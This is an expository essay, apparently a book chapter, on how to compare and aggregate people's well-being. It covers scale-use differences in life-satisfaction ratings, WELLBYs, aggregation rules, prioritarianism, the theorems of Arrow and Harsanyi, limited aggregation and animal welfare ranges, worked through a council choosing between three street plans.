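Adler keeps extended preferences but bases them on sympathy instead of empathy. The observer considers each life with care and concern for the person living it, and need not imagine becoming that person. Adler makes this change because asking observers whom they would rather be creates two problems. First, the options may be impossible. Sue Dean, born in 1980, could not have been Cleopatra or Shakespeare, who lived centuries earlier. Second, she may choose for the wrong reasons. She might prefer to be a nurse who dies in an epidemic because she admires him, without believing that his life went well for him. Adler also lets observers disagree, so comparisons between people have to draw on the preferences of many observers.

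This is an improvement, and it makes the observer's job more like a good friend's than an actor's. But someone must then combine the observers' rankings before anyone can combine the residents' utilities. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler, 2016) examines the parallel problem for ideal advisers who rank outcomes morally. If the advisers may disagree in any way, unanimity is the only rule that meets a short list of standard conditions on the combined ranking.

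Greaves and Lederman argue that the whole programme faces a trilemma if it aims to rescue the view that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences. Suppose that Ana and Ben would each prefer a park to a car park for themselves. Suppose also that everyone would rather be Ana with the car park than Ben with the park, and would rather be Ben with the car park than Ana with the park. If well-being follows both each person's preferences for themselves and the preferences everyone shares, the ranking is circular: Ana with the park is better off than Ana with the car park, who is better off than Ben with the park, who is better off than Ben with the car park, who is better off than Ana with the park.

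To break it, observers have to accept Ana's ranking of her own options and Ben's of his. But they can be rational and well informed, in the ordinary sense, without doing so. If the theory lets them refuse, it has to overrule some people's preferences about their own lives. It could instead hold that rational preferences never contradict the facts about who is better off. Two lives would then be incomparable whenever rational people disagreed about them, and in a country of any size someone will disagree about nearly every pair. If even one rational person thought education was harmful, nobody could count it as a benefit. The remaining option is to count observers as rational only if they all agree, and then to define being better off by what they agree on. Greaves and Lederman compare this to defining rational people as those who believe the truths of arithmetic, and then explaining that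 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it.

They recommend looking elsewhere, and one of their suggestions is to treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that can be compared between people. The corresponding idea for experiences is that some pains are simply more intense than others, whoever has them. An experience-based evaluator relies on this idea anyway, and the trilemma doesn't challenge it. The evaluator still faces Robbins's practical problem of finding out how intense the pains are.

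### How people use rating scales

Experiments can solve part of that problem. Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate things that are the same for everybody, such as the darkness of a grey circle on a scale from 0 to 100. If Ana calls a circle 80 and Ben calls the same circle 60, they most likely use the numbers differently. The survey had nine visual questions like this one, nine short descriptions of situations, and 33 questions about the person's own well-being. Benjamin and colleagues analysed the answers of 3,358 workers in the United States on Amazon's online job platform, after discarding many others for poor quality.

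They found that two numbers per person describe scale use fairly well. The shifter (*a* in the table of informational classes) is how much higher or lower someone marks than the average respondent, and the stretcher (*b*) is how widely that person spreads the marks. Of the two, only the stretcher can change which plan has the highest total, because the shifter adds the same amount to a person's rating of every plan. B would overtake A only if Ana spread her marks more than 1.75 times as widely as her neighbours do for the same feelings. Range normalisation assumes a ratio of 3.5.

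People who gave high marks to circles and lines also tended to give high marks to their own lives, but the correlation was only 0.12. The correlation for how widely people spread their marks was the same. Described situations gave much stronger correlations, of 0.39 and 0.46, but these may be partly spurious because people fill in what a description leaves out from their own lives. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question. The rest is specific to one subject, so questions about grey circles can't capture all the variation in how people use the scale to rate their lives. How widely each person spreads their marks appears to be stable, with nearly 90% of the variation persisting over about seven weeks.

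Correcting for differences in how people use the scale barely changed the relation between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age or income, but it did change several of the results for anxiety. Together with a correction for random error in people's answers, it cut the measured variance in well-being between people by more than half. Much of the apparent inequality in happiness may therefore come from differences in how people rate their happiness.

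The council could put the same questions to its three residents, but with only a few calibration questions, corrected scores for individuals are biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and correlations for whole groups. The sample is another weakness. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"* (2025), Kaiser praises the method as a major innovation and asks for more diverse and reliable respondents. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) describes the evaluation as interim because a revised version of the paper was still to come.

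Some people use only a few prominent values on the scale and round their answers to them. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that this rounding has a large effect and that less educated people are more likely to do it. If Ben used only 0, 5 and 10, he might give all three plans a 5, and his ratings would not affect how the plans rank.

### Whether the steps are equal

Even if everyone uses the scale in the same way, the step from 4 to 5 may be larger than the step from 8 to 9. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that stretching some steps and shrinking others can reverse almost any finding from such scales, so that without strong assumptions nobody can tell which of two groups is happier on average. Statistical methods designed for ordered categories don't avoid this problem. Fabian et al. (2024) show that the usual one, the ordered probit, assumes that underlying satisfaction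 is normally distributed, which implies equal steps whenever the reported answers are also normally distributed.

In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald compared people's satisfaction ratings with their later behaviour. People who report low satisfaction with a job or a home are more likely to leave it later, and the likelihood changes by roughly the same amount with each point on the scale. If the difference in feeling between a 3 and a 4 were much larger than between a 7 and an 8, we would expect the difference in the likelihood of leaving to be larger too. This is good evidence against severe distortions in the scale, but it assumes that the likelihood of leaving rises evenly with unhappiness. Because the finding concerns averages over many people, it also cannot show that Ana's 4 is the same as Ben's.

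More direct evidence comes from Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026). They asked people in Britain and the United States to drag the numbers 0 to 10 along a line until the gaps matched what they had meant by the numbers. They scored how unequal the gaps were, from 0 if all were equal to 1 if a single gap took up the whole scale. The average was 0.17, and other methods mostly gave scores between 0.12 and 0.17, so the gaps were only mildly unequal.

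Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated the results of 73 economics papers on well-being. About 60% of the estimates could change sign if any order-preserving distortion was allowed, which supports much of Bond and Lang's argument, but only about 25% could under a plausible distortion. The estimates' relative sizes were much less secure than their signs. For instance, the estimated income needed to make up for unemployment varied a good deal even with mild distortions.

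The result of adding up utilities depends on their relative sizes, so the council's case belongs in the insecure group. Plans A and C tie if the step from 4 to 5 is twice as large as each of the steps from 5 to 9. A scale of that shape can score as little as 0.08 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's index, less than half the average they measured. A's two-point lead over C is therefore less secure than it looks, although people's real distortions may have a different shape, and larger steps near the top would strengthen the case for A.

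### A price for a point

The British Treasury's 2021 guidance for government economists measures changes in different people's life satisfaction in a common unit, the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. The Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. A befriending service that raises the life satisfaction of 100 lonely people by half a point for two years produces 100 WELLBYs, worth £1.3 million.

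This calculation assumes that a point counts the same for a pensioner in Leeds as for a student in Cardiff, and that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 8 to 9. The assumption is more defensible for a ministry than for the council, because in a large group people who mark high and people who mark low partly cancel out. They will not cancel out if a policy helps people who mark differently from everyone else. Benjamin and colleagues found that scale use varies with age, income, education and employment, although it varied much more within such groups than between them. So the Treasury's method is probably safer for comparing two schemes that serve similar people than for comparing a scheme for pensioners with one for students.

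Comparing people's ratings with their own earlier ones removes any fixed tendency to rate higher or lower than others do, but it doesn't remove changes in how they use the scale. A dialysis patient whose rating has risen from 5 to 7 in two years may feel better, or she may now give a 7 to the same sort of day she used to rate a 5. The data would look the same in both cases, but her experience has adapted only in the first.

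A WELLBY also has no built-in zero. This does not matter for a scheme that improves the lives of people who would be alive anyway, because only the change counts. But when a scheme prolongs lives, the added years have to be compared with no life at all, so someone must choose a neutral point, the rating at which a year is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Suppose a heart programme adds 100 years of life at a rating of 6, and a therapy programme would produce 300 WELLBYs for the same money. The heart programme produces 600 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0 and 400 if it is 2, so it is the better choice in both cases. If the neutral point is 5, it produces only 100, and therapy is better. The form's label for 0, "not at all satisfied", does not settle where the neutral point is, because a person could be wholly dissatisfied with a life that was still worth having.

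Momentary feelings have a more natural zero, if Kahneman and colleagues are right that people can recognise a neutral moment. A zero that everyone recognises would help the council even without a common unit. If Ana's days under B are mostly worse than neutral and Ben's under A are mostly better, then Ana is worse off under B than Ben is under A, however many of his points equal one of hers.

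## Choosing a rule for combining utilities

Suppose the council has solved the problem of scales, so one point anywhere between 0 and 10 stands for the same difference in experience for Ana, Ben and Chloe. Plan A gives them utilities of 9, 4 and 4; plan B gives them 2, 6 and 6; and plan C gives them 5 each. The council still needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the three residents' utilities into one ranking of the plans. Each plan wins under some respectable rule.

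### Seven rules and three winners

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | **17** | 14 | 15 |
| Product | **144** | 72 | 125 |
| Sum of square roots | **7.00** | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| Sum of −1/rating | −0.611 | −0.833 | **−0.600** |
| Lowest rating | 4 | 2 | **5** |
| Majority vote (head-to-head wins) | 0 | **2** | 1 |
| Borda count | 2 | **4** | 3 |

Under the sum, a point counts the same whoever gets it, so Ana's 7 extra points under A outweigh the 4 that Ben and Chloe together would gain under B. This protects people with a lot at stake. But the sum doesn't depend on how the points are spread, so a plan with ratings of 10, 7 and 0 would tie with A.

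Maximin, the rule of choosing the plan with the highest minimum rating, protects whoever ends up worst off. On this street it selects C, which lowers Ana's rating by 4 points and raises her two neighbours' ratings by 1 point each, and it would still select C if her loss were much larger. Maximin can also produce ties. If a fourth resident had a rating of 1 under every plan, all three plans would tie. The usual fix, leximin, breaks such ties by setting the worst-off person aside and comparing the next worst off.

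The product has the unusual advantage of not requiring comparable units. Doubling all of Ana's ratings doubles the product for every plan, so their order stays the same. But the product does require a real zero. If a rating of 3 is the neutral point, everyone's numbers should drop by 3, and C then beats A by 8 to 6. The product can also mislead when lives fall below zero. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a plan that made two residents miserable could score well.

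A majority vote needs only each resident's order of preference. It gives everyone an equal say, and in a choice between two plans nobody can gain by exaggerating. But it ignores how much each resident gains or loses, so Ben and Chloe would outvote Ana even if they gained a tenth of a point each and she lost 7.

With three options, the Borda count, which also turns up in the training of AI models, gives a plan 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for a last place. A plan that everybody finds tolerable can do well under this rule, but supporters of a plan can also help it win by controlling the list of options. Suppose an architect draws two slightly worse versions of plan C, and all three residents rank them just below C. With five options, a first place is worth 4 points, and C now beats B by 9 to 8, although nobody has changed their mind about either plan.

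### How much priority for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the view its name. Its general formula is

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

where each u is one person's utility and g is a function that always rises, but less and less steeply. A prioritarian would never see an improvement in cutting Ana's 9 to a 4 if nobody else gained. Someone who values equality for its own sake has to find at least something good about it.

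A convenient choice for g is

g(u) = u^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where γ (gamma) sets the strength of the priority. At γ = 0 the formula gives the plain sum, at ½ it ranks plans by their square roots, and at 2 it becomes the sum of −1/rating. At γ = 1 the fraction has no value and the logarithm takes its place, which ranks plans exactly as the product does. As γ grows, the ranking approaches the one from the lowest ratings.

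On this street, A wins until γ reaches about 1.7, and C wins above that. B loses to C at every value of γ. At the changeover, a point for someone at 4 counts about four times as much as a point for someone at 9. The council can therefore decide between A and C by asking how many points it would be willing to take from a person at 9 to give one point to a person at 4.

Like the product, these formulas depend on where zero is. If the council added 10 to every rating, A would again have the higher sum of −1/rating, at −0.195 compared with −0.200 for the alternative. A council that uses priority weights therefore has to justify its choice of zero as well as its choice of γ.

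A utilitarian will suspect that some of the appeal of giving priority to the worse off comes from thinking about money. An extra £100 does more for a poor family than for a rich one, and people may assume the same of an extra point of well-being. But the ratings already include this difference, since they record how much better the poor family feels. Some of the intuition remains after this correction, as many people would still relieve a patient in agony before giving a slightly larger improvement to somebody who already feels well.

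### Arrow's theorem

The council might hope to avoid these judgements by working from rankings alone. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet five conditions, all of which look modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes them:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for any rankings people may have.
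- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking and never a circle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority voting can fail by producing a circle. Suppose Ana's order is A, B, C, Ben's is B, C, A, and Chloe's is C, A, B. Then two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Roughly speaking, any method that breaks the circle must let one person prevail over the other two on some pair. Arrow's proof shows that, under the remaining conditions, that person must then prevail on every pair, and is therefore a dictator. The Borda count avoids circles and dictators but violates independence, which is why the architect's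 extra drawings could change the winner.

Amartya Sen and others took the theorem to show that rankings contain too little information for good social choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Ana's preference for A over B looks the same in a ranking whether she would lose 7 points or a tenth of a point by getting B instead of A, so any method that uses only rankings must treat the two cases alike.

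With comparable units, the sum can distinguish them. It also meets the counterparts of all Arrow's conditions: it works for any set of ratings, never produces a circular ranking, follows unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and ranks A and B using only the ratings of A and B. Numerical ratings without comparable units don't make this possible. Under range normalisation, for example, including the lorry depot that nobody wanted changed the winner.

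### Harsanyi's theorem

Richer information makes it possible to add up the ratings, but does not explain why the council should add them rather than multiply them. John Harsanyi offered an explanation in 1955 with his aggregation theorem, which starts from choices under uncertainty. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present it with very little mathematics. It has three premises:

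1. What is better for each person follows expected utility theory, so the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
2. What is better overall follows expected utility theory too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex-ante Pareto principle ("ex ante" means before anyone knows how things will turn out).

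The conclusion is that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. A case with only two people, Ana and Ben, shows why. Each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. W(a, b) is the overall value when Ana has utility a and Ben has utility b, with W(0, 0) set to 0.

Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ana a and Ben b, and tails gives both of them 0. In the other, heads gives Ana a and Ben 0, and tails gives Ana 0 and Ben b. Either way, Ana has an even chance of a and Ben has an even chance of b, so the two tosses are equally good for each of them. By the Pareto principle they are equally good overall, which means that

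W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b)

If Ben stays at 0, only Ana's prospects matter. Giving her a for certain is as good for her as a gamble with probability a of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. So W(a, 0) is a times W(1, 0), and the same reasoning applies to Ben. The result is

W(a, b) = wa + vb

where w is W(1, 0) and v is W(0, 1). The argument assumes that Ana's and Ben's outcomes can occur in any combination, an assumption Harsanyi originally left unstated.

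The weight w is the overall value of giving Ana her best outcome and Ben his worst, and the premises do not determine its size. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. This makes the weights equal if the levels are comparable.

If the ratings are the utilities the theorem refers to, C cannot win, whatever the weights. For C to beat B, Ben's and Chloe's combined weight must be less than three times Ana's, but for C to beat A, it must be more than four times hers. A council that prefers C has to reject one of the theorem's premises or deny that the ratings are the right utilities.

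Harsanyi also relied on a theorem by Marcus Fleming that involves no gambles. Its main premise, separability, is that when two outcomes differ only for two people, everyone else's situation makes no difference to which outcome is better. Together with some technical conditions, this implies that overall value is a sum of some function of each person's well-being. That function can give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, as prioritarians propose, so the theorem supports prioritarianism as much as utilitarianism.

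### Whether the utilities measure well-being

Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem does not establish utilitarianism either, and the economist John Weymark later developed the objection. The utilities in the theorem represent people's preferences among gambles, and they may not measure how well a life goes.

Ana's case shows how utilities and ratings could differ. If a day she rates 9 has utility 1 and a day she rates 2 has utility 0, the utility of a day she rates 5 is the chance of the 9 that would make a gamble between the 9 and the 2 as good for her as a certain 5. If that chance is 43%, her utilities rise linearly with her ratings. If it is 77%, they follow −1/rating. If Ben's and Chloe's utilities also follow −1/rating, adding up everyone's utilities with equal weights would satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises and still make C the best plan.

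Utilitarians can close this gap with what John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected well-being is at least as high. Broome admits that this looks implausible at first. It implies that a guaranteed well-being of 5 is no better for anyone than a coin toss between 0 and 10. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Given impartiality, the theorem already requires the same attitude to risk for everyone, and risk neutrality seems the least arbitrary, but this is a weak reason to tell a cautious person that her caution is bad for her.

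Another reply is that amounts of well-being have no definite meaning until somebody gives them one. Hilary Greaves compares them to the sizes of boxes. "Twice as big" could refer to the length of a side or to the volume, and we are free to choose. We could likewise decide that gambles define differences in well-being. This reply helps little if we measure experience moment by moment, as Kahneman and colleagues propose, because that method already gives the amounts a meaning. Sen's objection is therefore particularly strong against an experience-based version of Harsanyi's argument.

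The theorem still links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. A council that accepts the theorem's premises and chooses C by adding up −1/rating must also think that Ana should prefer a certain 5 to a gamble between 9 and 2 unless the chance of the 9 is at least 77%. Many prioritarians avoid this by rejecting the ex-ante Pareto principle. They can agree that an even gamble between 9 and 2 is better for Ana than a certain 5, since its average is 5.5, and still judge it worse overall. But if the gamble affects nobody else, it is hard to see for whose sake the council would forbid it. The prioritarians' best answer is that priority belongs to people who actually end up badly off, and Ana may be one of them if she takes the gamble.

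### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged the premise that overall value follows expected utility theory. Suppose a hospital has one dialysis place and two patients who need it equally, and it is just as good for one to get it as for the other. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin is as good as giving the place to the first patient outright. Most people think the toss is better because it gives both patients a chance.

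A defender of Harsanyi can point out that the argument for a toss seems to apply again after the coin has landed. The hospital can then either give the winner the place or toss again, and if tossing were always better than giving the place to someone outright, the hospital would never treat anyone. Diamond's supporters can answer that the loser has already had a chance, but this implies that how good an outcome is depends partly on how it came about.

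Broome builds on that point. If the hospital passes a patient over without giving her a chance, it treats her unfairly, and this unfairness belongs in the description of the outcome. "The first patient gets the place after a fair toss" and "the first patient gets the place without a toss" are then different outcomes, and expected utility theory allows one to be better than the other. But the theory also rules out less as a result, because a detailed enough description of the outcomes could make almost any pattern of choice consistent with it.

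An experience-based evaluator can count the unfairness only if somebody feels it. A patient who loses a coin toss may be less bitter than one whom a committee passed over, which gives the hospital a reason to toss a coin. If neither patient will ever find out how the hospital chose, that reason disappears, and a strict hedonist has to accept that nothing is wrong with favouring the first patient.

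### When people agree for opposite reasons

The ex-ante Pareto principle seems almost undeniable when everyone shares the same forecasts. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) shows what can happen when forecasts differ, using the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at +1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0.

Suppose each man is 90% sure that he will win. Each expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4, so both prefer the duel. But one of them will lose, so their utilities will total −4 whoever wins. If the council respects their unanimous preference, it must favour the duel, even though calling it off would certainly give a higher total.

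Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility result of this kind in 1979. Mongin (2015) summarises his own later version in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. If people differ in both beliefs and tastes, an evaluator who follows expected utility theory and respects every unanimous strict preference must, under some technical conditions, copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. With the stronger Pareto principle, no consistent evaluation exists. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) notes that the standard theory allows rational people to hold different beliefs, so the problem can arise even when everyone is rational.

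Mongin calls agreement of this kind spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their old way of life, and the rest because they expect it to change very little. Mongin argues that an international organisation could not justify paying for the bridge by citing their agreement, because their reasons contradict each other.

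Gilboa and colleagues restrict the Pareto principle to choices in which everyone agrees on the probabilities of the results. They prove that society's utilities are then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. If the council gave the duellists equal weight, it would put each man's chance of winning at 50% and expect a utility of −2 for each.

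Averaging beliefs can go wrong too, even when people agree. In an example Mongin uses, two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn with very few white balls, say one in ten, and put it back. An observer asks them both how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Anyone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other person did too. If both answer 10%, the observer can infer that both balls were white and the number is certainly even, yet the average of their answers is still 10%. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves, for a variant of the Pareto principle, that problems also remain when people share the same range of probabilities instead of one exact figure.

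An experience-based evaluator can avoid most of this by separating feelings from forecasts. The council should ask Ana how she would feel on a quiet street and on a busy one, and ask a traffic engineer how likely each is under plan A. It then uses one set of probabilities to judge what is good for each resident. Judged this way, the duel is no longer better for both men, and Harsanyi's argument holds because it concerns what is good for people rather than what they prefer. The remaining difficulty is choosing which expert's probabilities to use.

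### Separate people

Some philosophers reject adding up people's utilities altogether. John Rawls wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A patient who accepts a painful injection today for the sake of her health next year gets the benefit herself, but if Ana loses 7 points so that her neighbours can gain, she gets nothing in return.

Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that this objection would also rule out taxing the rich to help people in need, since that too imposes uncompensated losses. The people in need also have only one life each. Chappell and Meissner then consider the worry that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers for happiness. Someone who has one dose of antidote for two poisoned strangers should not feel as indifferent as she would when choosing between a $20 bill and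 two tens. But a utilitarian can value each stranger separately and regret whichever death she cannot prevent, just as an art collector who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others can regret losing that painting.

John Taurek raised a harder version of the objection in 1977. He denied that several people's losses combine into a larger loss that outweighs one person's. If he had enough of a drug to save either one stranger or five, he would toss a coin. In T. M. Scanlon's best-known case, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and sparing him an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting a football match that a great many people are enjoying. Most people would rescue Jones no matter how many are watching.

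Parfit's explanation is that Jones is much worse off than the viewers. Giving priority to the worse off does help him, but under any finite weighting a large enough audience still outweighs him. Suppose a rescue raises Jones from 1 to 5 for that hour, and the interruption lowers each viewer from 7 to 6.9. If we add up the ratings, the match should continue if there are more than 40 viewers. If we add up −1/rating instead, it takes 387, which a minor match could easily attract. Chappell and Meissner suspect that the remaining intuition, that Jones should be rescued however many people are watching, is a mistake about large numbers, since people react in much the same way to a million viewers as to a billion.

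Parfit also argued against ignoring very small benefits. Suppose we would rather give one person an extra year of life than give any number of people an extra minute each. If we made that choice once for each person in a community of just over a million, everyone would gain a year. If we had instead given everyone else the extra minute each time, everyone would have gained about two years.

This is decisive against a policy of always ignoring the minutes, but less decisive about a single choice. When the choice is repeated, the minutes add up within each person's life, which Taurek and Scanlon can accept. Chappell and Meissner answer that giving everyone a minute is worth the same the first time as the millionth, so a single choice should follow the average of many, but a critic would deny this.

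### Limited aggregation

Limited aggregation is a compromise that allows smaller claims to be added up against a larger one only if each is large enough in comparison. A thousand people who would each lose a leg might together outweigh one who would die, but no number of people with mild headaches could. In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) defends a version that starts from what can be justified to individuals.

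Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least half as large as the strongest claim on the other side. Ana has 7 points at stake between A and B, and each neighbour has 2, so the neighbours' claims don't count and A is the better plan however many neighbours there are. Under the plain sum, two more neighbours like Ben would make B the best plan.

Adding a plan between A and B can make the ranking circular. Suppose Ana's ten neighbours are all at 4 under A and at 6 under B. An intermediate plan puts Ana at 5.5 and raises five of the neighbours to 6. Compared with A, Ana loses 3.5 and five people gain 2 each. Their claims are now large enough to count, and they total 10, so the intermediate plan is better than A. By the same reasoning, B is better than the intermediate plan. Yet A is better than B in a direct comparison, and Arrow's conditions forbid this kind of circle.

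Defenders can revise the test for which claims count, and Zhang develops a version for more complex cases. Or they can accept that the best choice depends on which plans are available. But then whoever draws up the list of plans has some control over the result, much as the architect did under the Borda count.

### Utilitarian verdicts without adding up

Utilitarians can also try to reach their usual verdicts without combining anyone's claims. Gustafsson's *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation* starts from an older argument for saving two people rather than one. Saving Ana alone is as good as saving Ben alone, since the two outcomes differ only in who is saved. Saving both Ben and Chloe is better than saving Ben alone, because it is better for Chloe and no worse for anyone else. So saving Ben and Chloe is also better than saving Ana alone.

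This argument works only when everyone would gain the same amount. To cover unequal gains, Gustafsson adds a principle about individual stakes: if moving from one outcome to the other would give each person the same gain or loss in one pair of outcomes as in another, then the outcomes in the first pair are equally good if and only if those in the second are.

These principles are enough to show that A is better than C:

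1. Start with C, where everyone is at 5, and compare it with ratings of 6, 4 and 5. Ana gains 1 and Ben loses 1.
2. The stakes are the same as in moving from 5, 6 and 5 to 6, 5 and 5. There, Ana and Ben only trade places, so those two outcomes are equally good. By the principle about stakes, 6, 4 and 5 is therefore as good as C.
3. The same reasoning for Ana and Chloe shows that 7, 4 and 4 is as good as C.
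4. Plan A, with 9, 4 and 4, is better for Ana than 7, 4 and 4 and the same for her neighbours. So A is better than C.

Every step compares individuals one at a time. Gustafsson proves that, for a fixed and finite population of at least two people, principles like these give exactly the utilitarian ranking. The argument is a good answer to Taurek if he objects only to the method of adding up. It will not persuade a prioritarian, because under the principle about stakes it doesn't matter how well off Ben was before he lost his point. Gustafsson acknowledges that egalitarians will reject the principle for similar reasons.

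*Separate people have independent value* directs the complaint back at those who make it, arguing that anyone who refuses to combine harms refuses to care about more than one person at once. This charge is fair against someone who thinks five deaths are no worse than one, but not against supporters of limited aggregation, who do add up claims of similar size.

### Matching the rule to the decision

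The choice of rule depends partly on what the evaluator knows and partly on what the decision is for.

| What the evaluator knows | Purpose | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only each person's ranking | An equal say for everyone | Majority vote, or a Borda count on a list fixed beforehand |
| Comparable units | The most good in total | Sum |
| Comparable levels but not units | Protecting the worst off | Highest minimum, with leximin for ties |
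| Comparable units and levels, and a fixed zero | More good, with extra weight for the worse off | Priority-weighted sum |
| A real zero for each person, but no comparable units | A compromise that does not depend on anyone's unit | Product, if nobody falls below zero |

The sum of utilities is the natural starting point for an ethics of experience, because an hour of a given pain feels equally bad whoever has it. Priority for the worse off is a further moral judgement, and anyone who adds it should say so. NICE roughly applies this priority by giving extra weight to severe conditions. Majority voting is reasonable when nobody trusts the ratings, or when the residents have a right to decide for themselves, but it does not measure how good their lives will be.

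The council should choose its rule before it sees the ratings, so that nobody can pick a rule to suit a favourite plan. It should then publish the ratings, the rule and the threshold at which the verdict would change. Here it could report that A has the highest total and stays ahead until a point for someone at 4 counts about four times as much as a point for someone at 9, after which C is best. It should add that B wins only if the council counts preferences and ignores how much each resident has at stake.

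Councillors who cannot agree on a rule may still be able to shorten the list. C beats B under every rule in the first table that uses the size of the ratings. Those who trust the ratings can therefore drop B and argue about whether 4 points for Ana are worth 1 point each from Ben and Chloe.

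## Beings who cannot give their own rating

The council's table has no row for Ben's dog or Chloe's baby. Suppose Ben adds one for the dog, giving plan A a 3 and plan C, which has a strip of grass, an 8. The human residents' ratings total 17 for A and 15 for C. The dog's 5 extra points for C would put C ahead if each is worth more than 0.4 of a human point, so the council needs to know what Ben meant by his 8. He may have meant a very good day for a dog, or a day as good as an 8 would be for him. With Ana, the council could collect the ratings first and deal with the scale later. But a proxy, meaning a person or method that evaluates on another being's behalf, has to use some scale to give a rating, so choosing the proxy largely decides the scale too.

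### Finding a proxy

A baby is the easier case, because it has a human nervous system and will be able to give its own rating in a few years. Until then, nurses can score its pain from its face, cries, breathing and limb movements. But people can dismiss these signs. Into the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. Mill's competent judges can't help, because nobody remembers being a baby. Chloe knows her baby's cries better than any nurse does, but her own wish for a quiet street may affect how she interprets them.

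Ben has the same advantage and the same bias with his dog. The general public has no stake in one particular dog, but its judgements about animals are influenced by several factors. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) reports three studies with 472 people, who judged torturing an animal to be worse than killing it. For human victims, the difference was much smaller or went the other way. How much of a mind people saw in the victim explained part of this, and a preference for human lives as such explained more. That preference played a smaller role in judgements about suffering, which suggests that the public is a less biased judge of an animal's pain than of its death. But the participants were judging how wrong an act was, while a proxy has to estimate how the act feels to the animal.

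Specialists can look for better evidence. Welfare Footprint's *Frequently asked questions* describes a method for inferring an animal's feelings from disrupted behaviour, physiology, the effects of painkillers and evolutionary reasoning, and notes that nobody can measure the feelings directly. If a lame hen walks more normally after a painkiller, her leg probably hurt. That is good evidence that she was having a bad day, but a ministry can't tell from it how her bad day compares with a dialysis patient's.

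### What a welfare range measures

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and their funders, tried to make that comparison for 11 farmed species. The project's central idea is the welfare range, the difference between the best and the worst an individual can feel at a given time. The "best" for a human is the average welfare of an average person in full health, not ecstasy. The project assumes hedonism and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

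In a simplified example, human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5. Moving a hen from a conventional cage to a cage-free barn raises her average from −2.5 to −1.25. A year of healthy human life is worth 50, so a year of the hen's improvement is worth 1.25/50, or 0.025 of a healthy human year. Forty hens together gain the equivalent of one healthy human year. The result also depends on where zero falls in the range. If chickens ranged from −9 to 1, which is the same width, and the reform again removed a quarter of the worst possible suffering, each hen would gain 2.25/50, or 0.045 of a healthy human year.

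A welfare range compares the strength of an animal's feelings with a person's at one moment, so a range of 0.5 doesn't mean that two animals are worth one person. An animal with that range that lives for ten years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a person who lives to eighty.

### From traits to estimates

The project's team had no way to measure how intense a feeling is, so it started from what feelings might be for. Some theories hold that pleasure and pain signal what is good or bad for an animal. Others hold that they let it compare very different options on a single scale, or help it learn. Each theory links feeling to abilities that researchers can observe. The team reviewed the literature on more than 90 traits, such as caring for young, behaviour that resembles depression, and reversal learning, which means giving up a response that used to bring a reward. It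 marked each trait as likely, unlikely or unknown in each species, and counted unknowns against the animal.

Several models then turned these marks into ranges relative to humans. In the simplest, the range is roughly the share of the traits that a species has. The 2023 estimates left out a model that gave every species the same range, because critics could accuse it of unfairly favouring animals. The project's later book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, gives that model a weight of 10%, one based on neurophysiology 30%, and a simple count of traits 60%, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Is RP’s Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*.

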